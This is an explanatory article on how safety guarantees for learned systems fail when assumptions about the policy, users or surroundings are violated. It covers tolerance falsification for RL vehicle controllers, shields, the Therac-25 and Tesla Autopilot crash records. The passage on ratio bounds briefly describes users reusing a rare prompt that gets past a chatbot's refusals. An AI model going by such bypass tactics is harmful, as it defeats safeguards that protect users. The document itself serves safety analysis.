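# How AI safety guarantees hold up when systems or users depart from what was assumed

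## What a safety guarantee assumes, and how departures are measured

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a claim, proved mathematically or backed by tests, that the system will stay within stated limits as long as stated assumptions hold. Engineers have made such claims about aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices for decades. Researchers now try to make them about systems whose behaviour comes from training, such as driving software, game-playing programs, chatbots, and agents that operate a computer on someone's behalf. For example, a guarantee that a car will not leave its lane might assume that the cameras work, the road is dry and the steering responds as it did in the simulator, and it would not cover driving where any of these is false.

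Evidence from testing depends on assumptions, just as a proof does. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in. One might conclude that the car probably fails less than once per million miles. If other motorists then get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, that conclusion no longer follows, even though the car has not changed.

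Dalrymple and colleagues prefer proofs to tests. They want developers to write down a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system affects everything around it, along with a specification of acceptable effects, and then to prove that the system meets the specification relative to that model. They answer the obvious objection that the model may be wrong by arguing that any strategy for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least puts those beliefs where people can inspect them. That is a fair answer, though writing the beliefs down only helps if someone inspects them.

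### Where the assumptions sit

Assumptions sit in four places: the system's policy, its users, its surroundings, and the specification of what counts as safe.

A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses its next action or output. For a robot, the policy turns sensor readings into movements. For a language model, it is a probability distribution over the next token (a word or a fragment of one) given the text so far. A *learned policy* is produced by training rather than written by a programmer. Many guarantees assume that the policy in use is the one somebody tested, which stops being true once a developer trains the model even slightly further. Others assume that the policy is the best possible one for some goal, but training only approximates such a policy.

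A guarantee may make assumptions about users, such as that a driver will keep watching the road or that customers will ask a chatbot roughly what the testers asked it. The second assumption has often been wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that testers evaluated ChatGPT for several months before its release, and that users found ways around its precautions within a day. The surroundings are everything else the system meets, such as tyre grip, other traffic, the software an agent works with, and other AI systems.

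Even when the policy, the users and the surroundings all match the assumptions exactly, the result can still be bad if the specification is wrong. A developer might want a chatbot that never gives harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases, so any rule precise enough to verify will leave something out. A system can follow the wrong rule reliably, and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes robustness as often necessary for safety but not sufficient for it.

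### Modelled and unmodelled departures

A *departure* is any difference between how the system, its users or its surroundings behave and how the guarantee assumes they behave. Researchers often call this a "deviation". Careful designers foresee some departures and account for them in the guarantee. For example, instead of assuming an exact value for road friction, they assume a range and prove the property for every value in it. Departures that the guarantee covers in this way are *modelled* departures.

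The set need not be a range of numbers. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) describes a set of every probability distribution within a chosen distance of the expected one. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) deals with systems that engineers draw as a diagram of states and the moves between them. A departure is a group of moves missing from the original diagram, and the analyst uses knowledge of the system to rule out moves that are physically impossible. Because nobody can model people accurately, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a class of possible behaviours for each person and proving the property for every one of them.

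Everything outside the set is an *unmodelled* departure, where the guarantee lapses, though the system may still be safe. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) gives a condition for this in systems that learn by trying things out. Even when the real dynamics fall outside the modelled set, the system stays safe as long as the worst outcome the model predicts is at least as bad as what really happens. But a designer who failed to foresee a departure rarely knows whether the model is too pessimistic or too optimistic about it.

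Designers could make the set enormous for safety, but the system would then be less useful. A car that must be safe against anything a pedestrian might conceivably do could not drive at all.

### Tolerance, margin and the safety case

The *tolerance* of a system is the set of departures under which its guarantee still holds. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) defines it for learned controllers as the largest set of changes to a system's parameters under which the controller still meets its requirement in every possible run. If a braking controller tuned for a 1,500 kg van still stops the van in time at any weight from 1,300 kg to 2,100 kg, that range is its tolerance. The *margin* is the distance from the expected value to the nearest failure. Here it is 200 kg, because the nearest failure occurs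 when the van is lighter than expected. The controller can also handle an extra 600 kg, but quoting only that figure would overstate how much the weight can safely vary.

Margins tend to shrink when several things change together. A van that copes with extra weight or worn tyres alone may fail with both, so engineers have to look for the worst combination. Zhang and colleagues consider it intractable to compute the full tolerance of neural network controllers, so they search for the smallest departure that makes the controller fail. Finding a failure 5% away from the expected conditions proves that the margin is no more than 5%, but finding no failure proves little about the margin.

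A developer who wants to put a system into use has to combine proofs, test results and assumptions into one structured argument, usually called a *safety case*, that the system is acceptably safe in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which introduced it formally in 1965. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common layout, which consists of claims (such as that the model cannot do a certain harmful thing), evidence (such as test results), and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims.

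The assumptions concern the "given setting", and they are hard to keep true for AI. Feakins and colleagues complain that safety cases for the most capable models mostly rest on the model's state at release, when evaluators have looked for problems and found none. Aircraft engineers base their safety cases on design decisions throughout development and update them until the aircraft is retired. Lee and colleagues add that a company that builds a product on another firm's language model may not control when that firm updates it, and so cannot freeze the configuration that the safety case describes. The policy can then depart from the tested one without any decision by the company.

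### Two ways to measure a change in behaviour

A change in a policy has no natural unit of measurement, and the analyst's choice of unit can determine whether any guarantee remains.

The additive measure is *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51% of the time are 1% apart. Suppose that a new policy differs from the tested one by at most d at each step, whatever has happened up to then, and that the surroundings respond as before. Over T steps, the probability of any event then changes by at most

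1 − (1 − d)^T

To prove this, we run the two policies on shared random numbers, arranged so that they make the same choice as often as possible. As long as they have agreed so far, they differ at the next step with probability at most d. They therefore agree for the whole run with probability at least (1 − d)^T, in which case either both have an accident or neither does. The argument appears in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which is about improving a policy in limited steps. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for language models, in which each token is a step and the limit may differ from one position to the next.

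With a change of only d = 0.1% per token over T = 1,000 tokens, a page or two of text, the bound is about 63%. If the tested model failed once in a million runs, the new one could therefore fail in about 63% of runs without violating the bound. Keeping the total change to 1% over the same 1,000 steps would require d to be about 0.001%. The same calculation applies to a model of the system's surroundings. If that model is wrong with probability at most 0.1% per step, the formula from Dalrymple and colleagues gives only a 37% assurance that a proof about 1,000 steps holds in reality.

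This is a worst case, and most real changes do far less harm. If two versions of a chatbot diverge because one writes "large" and the other "big", the difference is harmless. The 63% figure applies only if nearly every divergence leads to the accident. Claiming a better figure requires a further assumption about which divergences matter. The position of a change also matters. Mao and colleagues observe that an early change alters the context for every later token, so their training method allows less change at the start of a response than at the end.

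The multiplicative measure uses ratios. If every complete run is at most c times as likely under the new policy as under the tested one, then summing over the runs that end in failure shows that a failure probability of p becomes at most c × p. With c = 100, one in a million becomes at most one in 10,000.

Under a ratio limit of c, no run can become more than c times as likely as it was under the tested policy, so a catastrophe that the tested policy almost never caused stays rare, and one that it could not cause stays impossible. A limit on total variation gives less protection against rare catastrophes. If the total variation over a whole run is 0.1% and all of it falls on the catastrophe, a probability of one in a million becomes about one in a thousand. However, a ratio limit allows much larger changes in everyday behaviour. Two policies can satisfy c = 100 and still have a total variation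 of 99%, which means that they do almost nothing alike. A ratio limit is also less useful for common failures. If the probability of failure, p, is 5%, a total variation of 0.1% can raise it to at most 5.1%, whereas c = 100 gives an upper bound of 500%, which rules nothing out.

Some designs have a ratio limit built in. In *quantilization*, a system ranks the actions that a trusted source, such as human demonstrators, might take, and picks at random from the best-scoring share. If it picks from the top 1%, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under the trusted source. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the idea with a large heap of apples, one of them rotten, from which a random pick is very likely fine. It leaves open how to estimate the error and how to choose an acceptable level of risk.

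The ratio has to be limited over the whole run, because limits on single steps multiply. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, train a controller for a new task while keeping its choices close to those of a safe base policy. If each action is at most α times as likely as before, the failure probability over T steps rises by a factor of at most α^T. For α = 1.001 and 1,000 steps, that factor is 2.7, so a failure probability of one in a million under the base policy stays below three in a million. The additive bound gave 63% for the same 0.1% per step and 1,000 steps. For α = 1.01, the factor is about 21,000, and the limit on the failure probability rises to about 2%. Cloete and colleagues note that the bound always becomes useless if runs are long enough, and they recommend it for short ones.

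Establishing p and c is hard. By the formula Cloete and colleagues use for their base policy, an evaluator needs about three million runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million. Sampling can't establish that a ratio holds for events too rare to appear in the sample, so the limit generally has to come from how the system is built. Users can also break the limit with little effort. Someone who finds the one prompt in a billion that gets past a chatbot's refusals, and then sends it every time, has made that prompt a billion times more frequent.

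### Guarantees that rest on a game

Some guarantees assume that the system plays a game well. A *best response* is the strategy that earns a player the most against the strategies the others are using, and a *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. For example, suppose two drivers meet on an unmarked lane, and each can keep to their own left or right. If they choose the same side, they pass and each earns 1. Otherwise they collide and each earns 0. "Both keep right" is a Nash equilibrium because neither driver gains by switching alone, and so is "both keep left". If the oncoming driver keeps right with probability q, keeping right earns q on average and keeping left earns 1 − q. Keeping right therefore remains the best response as long as q is above one half, which gives this equilibrium a wide margin.

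Other equilibria have little or no margin, so small mistakes (which game theorists call trembles) may lead to a quite different outcome. So may an approximate equilibrium, in which players could still gain a little by switching strategies. The lane example also shows that a game can have several equilibria, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't favor any of them. A more basic doubt about a learned policy is whether it plays a best response at all. Training stops when the policy does well enough in the situations it has met, and its *exploitability*, the amount a determined opponent could still win against it, may be large. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats these as open problems, including how well proposed safety mechanisms hold up when the AI has actions that nobody anticipated and when the analyst swaps one equilibrium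 concept for another.

Each of the nine cases below has a guarantee whose assumptions were stated or clearly relied on, and evidence from mathematics, experiment or use about what happens when one of those assumptions is slightly false. The cases range from a vehicle, where engineers can measure the departure in physical units, to AI systems that argue against each other, where the guarantee assumes that each argues as well as it can. The cases are not a random sample, so the number of failures among them does not show how often guarantees fail in general.

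## Learned vehicle controllers when the vehicle changes slightly

After a vehicle leaves the factory, its tyres wear, its load varies, and its motor and steering start to respond slightly differently from the simulator in which engineers developed its controller. These changes matter most when the controller comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts its policy to earn more of a numerical reward. Such a controller may have learned behaviour that works only on the exact car it trained on. Zhang and colleagues, whose definition of tolerance appeared in the previous section, developed a way to search for the smallest change in a vehicle that makes its controller break a safety rule.

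Zhang and colleagues' main example is CarRun, a simulated four-wheeled car that must drive between two boundaries without crossing them or going too fast. With the simulator's normal settings, the trained controller obeyed both limits. When they changed how strongly the car responded to steering and speed commands, the same controller drove erratically and crossed a boundary.

### A safety rule with a score

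Rewards make poor safety rules because a controller can earn a high total reward while occasionally doing something forbidden, and because a requirement such as "stop within the next three seconds" is hard to express as a reward. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Zhang et al., 2026) therefore writes the safety rule in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about how measured quantities behave over time. The language's main operators are "always" and "eventually", each of which can apply to a stretch of time. For example, the paper uses it to require that airspeed stay within a set fraction of its target during the last few seconds of a run.

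The rule for CarRun is

always (|y| < C₁ and |v| < C₂)

where y is the car's sideways position, v is its speed, and C₁ and C₂ are the limits. Every run gets a score as well as a pass or fail. The score for "|y| < C₁" at one moment is C₁ − |y|, the room left before the car reaches the limit. For "and" we take the smaller of the two scores, and for "always" we take the smallest score over the whole run:

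score = the minimum over time of min(C₁ − |y|, C₂ − |v|)

Suppose the limits are 1 metre sideways and 2 metres per second. If the car, at its closest, comes within 0.2 metres of the sideways limit and 0.5 metres per second of the speed limit, the run scores 0.2, the smaller margin. A negative score means the car broke the rule. A computer searching for failures can use the score to tell which of two safe runs came closer to breaking the rule. The score is crude, though, because it compares metres with metres per second as if they were the same unit.

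### From a changed car to a pair of numbers

Zhang and colleagues represent changes in the car with adjustable parameters in the simulator. CarRun has two, a turn multiplier (normally 20) and a speed multiplier (normally 0.5), which scale the effect of the controller's commands. A larger speed multiplier makes the car accelerate harder for the same command, as it might if the motor were stronger than the designers believed. Each pair of values represents one possible car, and the departure is the difference between that pair and the normal one.

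The controller's tolerance is the largest set of pairs of values for which every possible run scores zero or more. If even one starting position leads the car over the boundary, that pair is outside the tolerance. Zhang and colleagues mention a looser version that would allow a small probability of failure, but leave it for future work.

Nobody can compute this set exactly for a controller of this kind. Zhang and colleagues treat the controller as a black box: they can feed it inputs and watch the outputs but cannot reason about what happens inside. To show that even one pair of values is safe, they would have to rule out failure from every starting position and under every random disturbance, then do the same for every other pair. Checking the edges of a region would not be enough, because the safe set can have holes or consist of separate pieces.

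The analysis can also describe only departures that its parameters capture. A puncture that pulls the car to the left does not scale its steering or speed, so no pair of multipliers represents it. A large tolerance for the multipliers therefore gives no assurance about punctures.

### Searching for the smallest change that causes a failure

Instead of computing the tolerance, Zhang and colleagues try to find a failure as close as possible to the normal settings. They call this *tolerance falsification*. Small departures interest them most because they are the likeliest to occur in practice. The search has two layers:

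1. The outer search proposes a batch of departures, such as several pairs of multipliers.
2. For each departure, the program sets up a simulator with those values.
3. The inner search runs the controller in that simulator many times, varying conditions such as the starting position, and looks for the run with the lowest score.
4. The program rates the departure by its lowest score and its distance from the normal settings. The best result is a small departure with a negative score.
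5. The outer search uses these ratings to propose the next batch, and the process repeats until the simulation budget runs out.

Both layers use an evolutionary method called CMA-ES, which samples a cloud of candidates, keeps the better ones, and moves and reshapes the cloud around them. Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler design that adds the score and the distance together and runs a single search, and found that it tends to miss small departures that only just break the rule.

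They also added a heuristic based on the idea that a controller overfits to the car it trained on. It compares the worst run found under a departure with the worst run under normal settings, and lower similarity counts as a warning. In CarRun, the multiplier pairs (16.566, 0.409) and (15.136, 0.447) are almost equally far from normal (0.190 and 0.184) and have similar worst scores (0.130 and 0.125). The similarity is 0.900 for the first pair and 0.995 for the second, so the heuristic steers the search towards the first.

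The experiment ran each search method three times on each of six simulated systems. Each run of the two-layer search tried 100 departures with 100 simulations each, and each run of the single search used the same total of 10,000 simulations. The table shows the smallest departure that each method found to cause a violation.

| System and task | What changes | Single search | Two layers | Two layers with heuristic |
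|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander: land near a target without tilting too far | wind, turbulence, gravity | none found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| CarCircle: drive in a circle between two walls | force, speed and steering response | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| Cruise control: keep a safe gap to the car ahead | own mass, braking and acceleration of the car ahead | could not run | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| CarRun: drive between two boundaries | speed and steering response | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
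| CartPole: balance a pole on a moving cart | masses, pole length, pushing force | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| Water tank: hold the water at a set level | inflow and outflow rates | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

The distances are *normalised*, meaning that the program rescales each parameter before combining the changes. Otherwise a change of 1 would count the same in a multiplier whose normal value is 20 as in one whose normal value is 0.5. Each distance is the square root of the sum of the squared rescaled changes. The two CarRun pairs above are consistent with dividing each change by the width of the range searched, about 30 for one multiplier and 0.6 for the other. If that is the rescaling used, a distance of 0.156 corresponds to changing the first multiplier alone by about 4.7 (23% of its normal value) or the second alone by about 0.09 (19%).

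LunarLander's 0.020 is therefore a small fraction of the range the researchers chose to search, not a 2% change in gravity. If they had searched a range twice as wide, the same failure would have had a distance of 0.010. This makes it risky to rank the six controllers by these numbers. An engineer would first have to convert the distances back into physical units and estimate how much the real vehicle is likely to vary.

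CarRun also shows why a margin has to be based on the worst direction of change. The search found no violation at the two pairs described above, at distances of 0.190 and 0.184, but it found one elsewhere at 0.156. The car seems to handle a fairly large change of one kind but fail after a smaller change of another.

Each distance in the table is an upper limit on the margin, because a better search might find a smaller one. The CarCircle figure fell from 0.143 to 0.102 and then to 0.068 as the search improved, while the controller stayed the same. An engineer who had used only the single search might have overestimated the margin by at least a factor of two.

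When the search finds no failure at a given departure from the assumed conditions, it has tried only about 100 runs there. If those runs were a random sample, 100 safe ones would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3%. Because the inner search deliberately looks for bad runs, it is better than random sampling at finding them, but it doesn't yield a confidence figure. Any failure it finds is certain, at least in the simulator.

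### Exact answers for systems with few states

The tolerance can be computed exactly when the system is simple enough to draw as a diagram of states and moves. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) does this for systems in which a controller interacts with its surroundings through a limited list of actions. A departure is again a set of moves missing from the diagram, in this case the diagram of the surroundings. The *safe environmental envelope* consists of all the largest sets of these moves that can be added without breaking the safety rule.

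Their running example has surroundings with three states, numbered 1 to 3, and two actions, *a* and *b*. The surroundings start in state 1, where action *a* leads to state 2, and after that only *b* can happen. The controller always blocks *b*. The safety rule allows *a* at most twice and never allows *b*. In the original diagram, *a* happens once and everything stops, so the system is safe.

Now suppose that the real surroundings allow extra *a* moves. For *a* to happen three times in a row, the system has to pass through four states, and since there are only three, it must visit one of them twice. That means there is a loop, and a loop would let *a* happen forever. An extra set of moves is therefore safe exactly when it creates no loop that the system can reach from state 1. This leaves three largest safe sets:

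- moves from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 3;
- moves from 1 to 3 and from 3 to 2;
- any moves out of 3, as long as nothing leads into it.

The surroundings are safe if all their extra moves fit inside one of these sets. Combining sets may not be safe. For example, the moves from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 2 are each harmless alone but form a loop together. This system is simple enough for the analyst to list every dangerous combination, unlike the van with extra weight and worn tyres.

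Meira-Góes and colleagues also applied the method to a model of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose design flaw caused overdoses, several of them fatal. A nurse selects a beam by typing "x" for X-ray or "e" for electron, presses enter, waits for the machine to report that it is ready, and presses "b" to fire. An X-ray is safe only if a part called the flattener has rotated into place. Both the Therac-25 and the earlier Therac-20 pass standard verification as long as the nurse follows that sequence.

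The two machines have different envelopes. If the nurse types "e", goes back with the up arrow and changes the entry to "x", the Therac-20 stays safe because a hardware interlock prevents it from firing until the flattener is in place. The Therac-25 has no such interlock and can fire too early. Meira-Góes and colleagues then changed the software in their model so that it ignored the keyboard until the flattener had finished rotating, and the envelope became as large as the Therac-20's. This demonstrates the method on a flaw that was already well known, and shows that two designs can pass the same proof but have very different tolerances.

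The time needed to compute an exact answer grows exponentially with the number of states in the worst case. The basic algorithm had not finished with the Therac-25 after five minutes, though a version that skips redundant combinations took about five seconds. The answer is also exact only for departures that the diagram can express. Meira-Góes and colleagues add new moves between existing states and leave adding new states to later work. A car's speed and position vary continuously and its controller is a neural network, so no small diagram captures the car and controller together exactly.

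### Training for a wider tolerance

An engineer who finds a failure close to the normal settings can retrain the controller. One common method, *domain randomisation*, trains a single controller in many simulated versions of the vehicle that differ in properties such as mass and friction. There is limited evidence for the natural expectation that such a controller tolerates larger changes than an ordinary one, because most studies measure something else.

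Zhang and colleagues took their CarCircle and CarRun controllers from earlier work on robust training, which had made them more robust than the standard version of the same algorithm. CarCircle still had the second-smallest violating distance of the six systems. This doesn't show that robust training failed, because Zhang and colleagues did not test an ordinary controller, which might have done worse on the same task. The earlier training also dealt with errors in what the controller observes, whereas the search changed how the car responds to commands.

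More recent work has the same gap. *Learning to Adapt* (2026) trains controllers on ranges of parameters, including a simplified car whose uncertain parameters vary by up to 50% either way. The controllers tracked their targets more accurately than the alternatives, but the tests stayed inside the training ranges, so they give little evidence of where the controllers begin to fail. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) changed the body mass of simulated walking robots and added noise to their actions and observations. When the mass changed, its policies earned the highest reward of the methods compared. But reward is an average, so a controller can earn a high one while occasionally breaking a safety rule.

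Testing whether robust training helps a controller tolerate larger vehicle changes would require running the same falsification search on an ordinary and a robustly trained controller for the same task, with the same parameters and simulation budget, and comparing the smallest changes that cause a violation. It would also help to search outside the training range, since a controller trained on masses from 50% to 150% of normal could start failing at 151%.

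Retraining creates a further problem for any guarantee based on tests. *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation* (2026) points out that updating a neural network's shared parameters shifts every trajectory a little, so engineers have to repeat all earlier tests. Fixing one failure can break the controller's response to a nearby disturbance that it used to handle. The paper proposes a checkable rule that the updated controller must exactly reproduce a recorded set of successful runs. The rule protects only those runs, and engineers would still need to repeat on the new controller any falsification search they ran on the old one.

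### Shields that update their model

Another approach leaves the learned controller unchanged and puts a second program, called a *shield*, between it and the vehicle. The shield checks each proposed action against a model of the vehicle and its surroundings, and replaces the action if the model indicates danger. The safety argument then concerns the shield and depends heavily on the accuracy of the model, so it matters little that the controller is a black box.

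Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, built a shield that can override the learned controller of a small drone as it learns to fly up and down close to the ground. Their model combines the known basic physics with an unknown disturbance, whose range the program estimates at each position and speed. They treat safety as a game in which the shield acts to keep the drone off the ground and the disturbance acts to force it down. Solving the game gives every state a value. While the value is positive, the shield can keep the drone safe against even the worst disturbance in the estimated range, so the learned controller can take any action. The shield takes over when the value falls to zero.

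This works as long as the range contains the real disturbance. Fisac and colleagues tested a disturbance outside the range by switching on a fan while a drone was flying. With the ordinary shield, the drone could hit the ground. They then added a check that compares the model's predictions with the drone's measurements and makes the shield activate earlier when the two disagree. With the check, the drone backed away from the disturbed region.

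Stepping in earlier can help because the model doesn't have to be right everywhere. If the range contains the real disturbance at every state where the value equals some number, such as 0.3, the shield can keep the drone among the states with values of 0.3 or more, even if the model is wrong closer to the ground. The proof assumes that the disturbance is a fixed function of the drone's state. Switching on a fan in mid-flight violates that assumption, so the theorem does not strictly cover the fan test, which is evidence from one experiment.

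Other shields use a probabilistic model, which includes, for example, the chance that a car skids if it brakes at a given speed. The probabilities usually come from data, and a single best estimate can be badly wrong. If a car has braked 100 times without skidding, the best estimate of the skid probability is zero, but a true probability of 2% would produce the same record about 13% of the time. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds shields that allow for a set of possible probabilities, and shows in experiments that shields based on single estimates can violate safety. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses previously collected data to calculate an interval for each probability, so that all the intervals contain the true values with a stated confidence, and then plans for the worst case within them.

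The intervals account for uncertainty about a vehicle that stays the same. If the tyres wear out after the engineers collect the data, the intervals describe the vehicle as it was, and the stated confidence no longer applies. More data from before the wear would make the problem worse by narrowing the intervals around the wrong values.

An *adaptive shield* keeps updating its model while the system runs. Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, tested one on simulated traffic lights. The program counts how often each change in traffic follows each light setting, gives newer observations more weight, and periodically builds a new shield from the updated probabilities. In one experiment, traffic from one direction rose to 65% of all arriving cars after 500 seconds. The shields cut total waiting time by orders of magnitude compared with the lights alone.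 But the first updated shield arrived only at 1,000 seconds, and the shields designed to interfere least needed several more updates before they helped. A delay like this makes drivers wait longer at a traffic light, but in a braking system it could cause the crash that the shield is there to prevent.

This shield also takes the structure of the model as given. It learns how likely each change is on a list that the designers wrote. It minimises an average cost and does not forbid any state outright, so it offers much weaker assurance than "the car never crosses the boundary". *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas in a shield that updates its model and allows for the uncertainty in its estimates, and examines how often the model needs updating.

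*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the problem of a changed vehicle. Its simulated robots, including a car, face different gravity, friction, mass, damping and inertia in each episode, and the controller isn't told the values. The program estimates how the robot now behaves from its recent movements. When the robot gets close to an obstacle, the shield samples several actions from the controller, predicts where each would lead, and allows a safety margin based on how wrong its recent predictions have been. It then picks one of the actions that still look safe. Kwon and colleagues also train the controller to avoid actions that tend to lead to violations.

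Training used values between 0.3 and 1.7 for each hidden parameter. Testing used values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and added more obstacles. Outside the training range, the combination of training and shield still had few violations and good task performance, while most of the other methods became erratic. This is better evidence about unfamiliar conditions than a test inside the training range, but it measures average violation rates in a simulator and doesn't identify the smallest change that causes a violation.

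Their theorem is a limit on the long-run share of time steps in which the robot breaks the rule. It assumes that the true next state falls within the predicted margin with probability at least 1 − δ. The share is then at most

δ + ε(1 − δ)

where ε covers the cases in which the shield has no safe action to choose. Kwon and colleagues aimed for δ = 2%. If ε is zero, the theorem allows violations in 2% of steps, or about 20 steps in an episode of 1,000. If ε is 10%, the limit rises to 11.8%, and the theorem itself says only that ε lies somewhere between 0 and 1. At ε = 1 the limit is 100%, which rules out nothing.

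The assumption about prediction errors is also most doubtful just after a sudden change, and the margin widens only after the program has made some bad predictions. Kwon and colleagues name false confidence as the main risk of their method, particularly when the data used to build the predictor contain few extreme conditions. They recommend using the shield as one of several layers of protection. Even a perfect model cannot always prevent a crash. If a car is already sliding on ice towards a wall, the shield may correctly predict that every available action ends in a collision, and it can then only choose the one with the least bad score.

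## Partial driving automation and drivers who stop watching

When the learned controller on Fisac and colleagues' drone got into trouble, a shield took over, but in most cars with driving automation the backup is the driver. On the scale published by the standards body SAE, a *Level 2* system steers, brakes and accelerates but needs a person to supervise it constantly. Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, has an unusually detailed public record because the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating it in 2021.

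Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which keeps a set speed and a distance from the car in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), drivers must keep their hands on the wheel at all times, pay attention to the road, and steer or brake when necessary.

### The argument for safety and the assumption that failed

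Tesla's account of the driver's role implies a conditional argument:

1. Autopilot sometimes fails to respond to a hazard, such as a stopped lorry.
2. Whenever that happens, the driver is watching and ready to take over.
3. A driver who is watching has enough time to brake or steer.
4. The car therefore avoids the crash, or at least hits the obstacle more slowly.

Steps 2 and 3 are both assumptions about the driver, and the crash records make it possible to test them separately.

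NHTSA opened its investigation after Teslas on Autopilot repeatedly hit emergency vehicles stopped at the scene of an earlier accident. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers 16 crashes into emergency and road maintenance vehicles. Where video existed, the scene was visible for an average of 8 seconds before impact. In the 11 crashes with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the collision, far too late for the driver to take over.

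The investigation, numbered EA22002, grew to cover 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the closing report, sets aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was unrelated to the investigation. The other 467 fell into three groups:

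- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard.
- In 145 crashes, the car left the road after losing grip, for example in the wet.
- In 111 crashes, the driver's own steering had switched off Autosteer, apparently without the driver meaning it to, and the car left the road.

NHTSA concluded that foreseeable misuse by drivers played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes and many more with serious injuries. It gave no total for crashes involving misuse, and some of the 467 crashes may have had other causes.

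The frontal crashes give the clearest test of the argument. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 of them:

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

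At 70 mph a car travels about 156 metres in 5 seconds, so step 3 of the argument held comfortably in more than half of these crashes, but step 2 failed. In 82% of the 135 crashes where investigators could establish the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. But in the eight crashes with under 2 seconds of warning, even an attentive driver might only have reduced the damage.

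These figures come only from crashes and leave out drivers who saw the lorry and braked, so they don't measure how often drivers stop watching. They do show that drivers sometimes failed to respond for many seconds at a time, and an argument that assumes continuous supervision does not account for these lapses.

The other two groups involve different assumptions. In the 111 accidental overrides, the driver may have believed that the car was still steering. In the detailed part of the analysis, 43 of 55 such cars crashed within 5 seconds of the override. The loss-of-grip crashes happened in conditions outside Tesla's recommendations for the system.

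### Why the system causes the departure

Automation is itself partly the cause of a driver's inattention, whereas a worn tyre departs from the simulator's assumptions for reasons unrelated to the controller. Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that automation leaves people to monitor for rare failures, which they do badly.

Psychologists call the resulting lapse *automation complacency*. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), volunteers in a simulator did several flight-like tasks at once while automation handled one of them, monitoring gauges. After about 20 minutes, volunteers whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, volunteers noticed failures well in both conditions.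 Motorway drivers officially have only one task, but they can easily add another by using a phone or having a conversation.

It is dangerous to multiply the system's failure rate by the driver's as though the two were independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system mishandles a hazard once in 100 hours and drivers miss 1% of those hazards, which gives one crash in 10,000 hours. Engineers then improve the software until it mishandles a hazard once in 1,000 hours. If drivers still missed 1%, there would be one crash in 100,000 hours. But if drivers relax and now miss 20%, there is one crash in 5,000 hours, twice the rate before the improvement.

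NHTSA also found that some features of Autopilot discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving. In comparable systems it tested, lane-centring paused when the driver nudged the wheel, then resumed by itself. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering, and Autosteer switched off if the driver persisted. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for pairing a weak attention check with such a capable system. It also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) records that the department found the term misleading in December 2025, and that Tesla has since dropped it from its marketing in California.

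Regulators could reasonably expect Tesla to plan for drivers who stop watching. When NHTSA upgraded its investigation, it took the position that driver misuse does not rule out a defect in the system, particularly when the misuse is foreseeable from the system's design.

### What driver monitoring can measure

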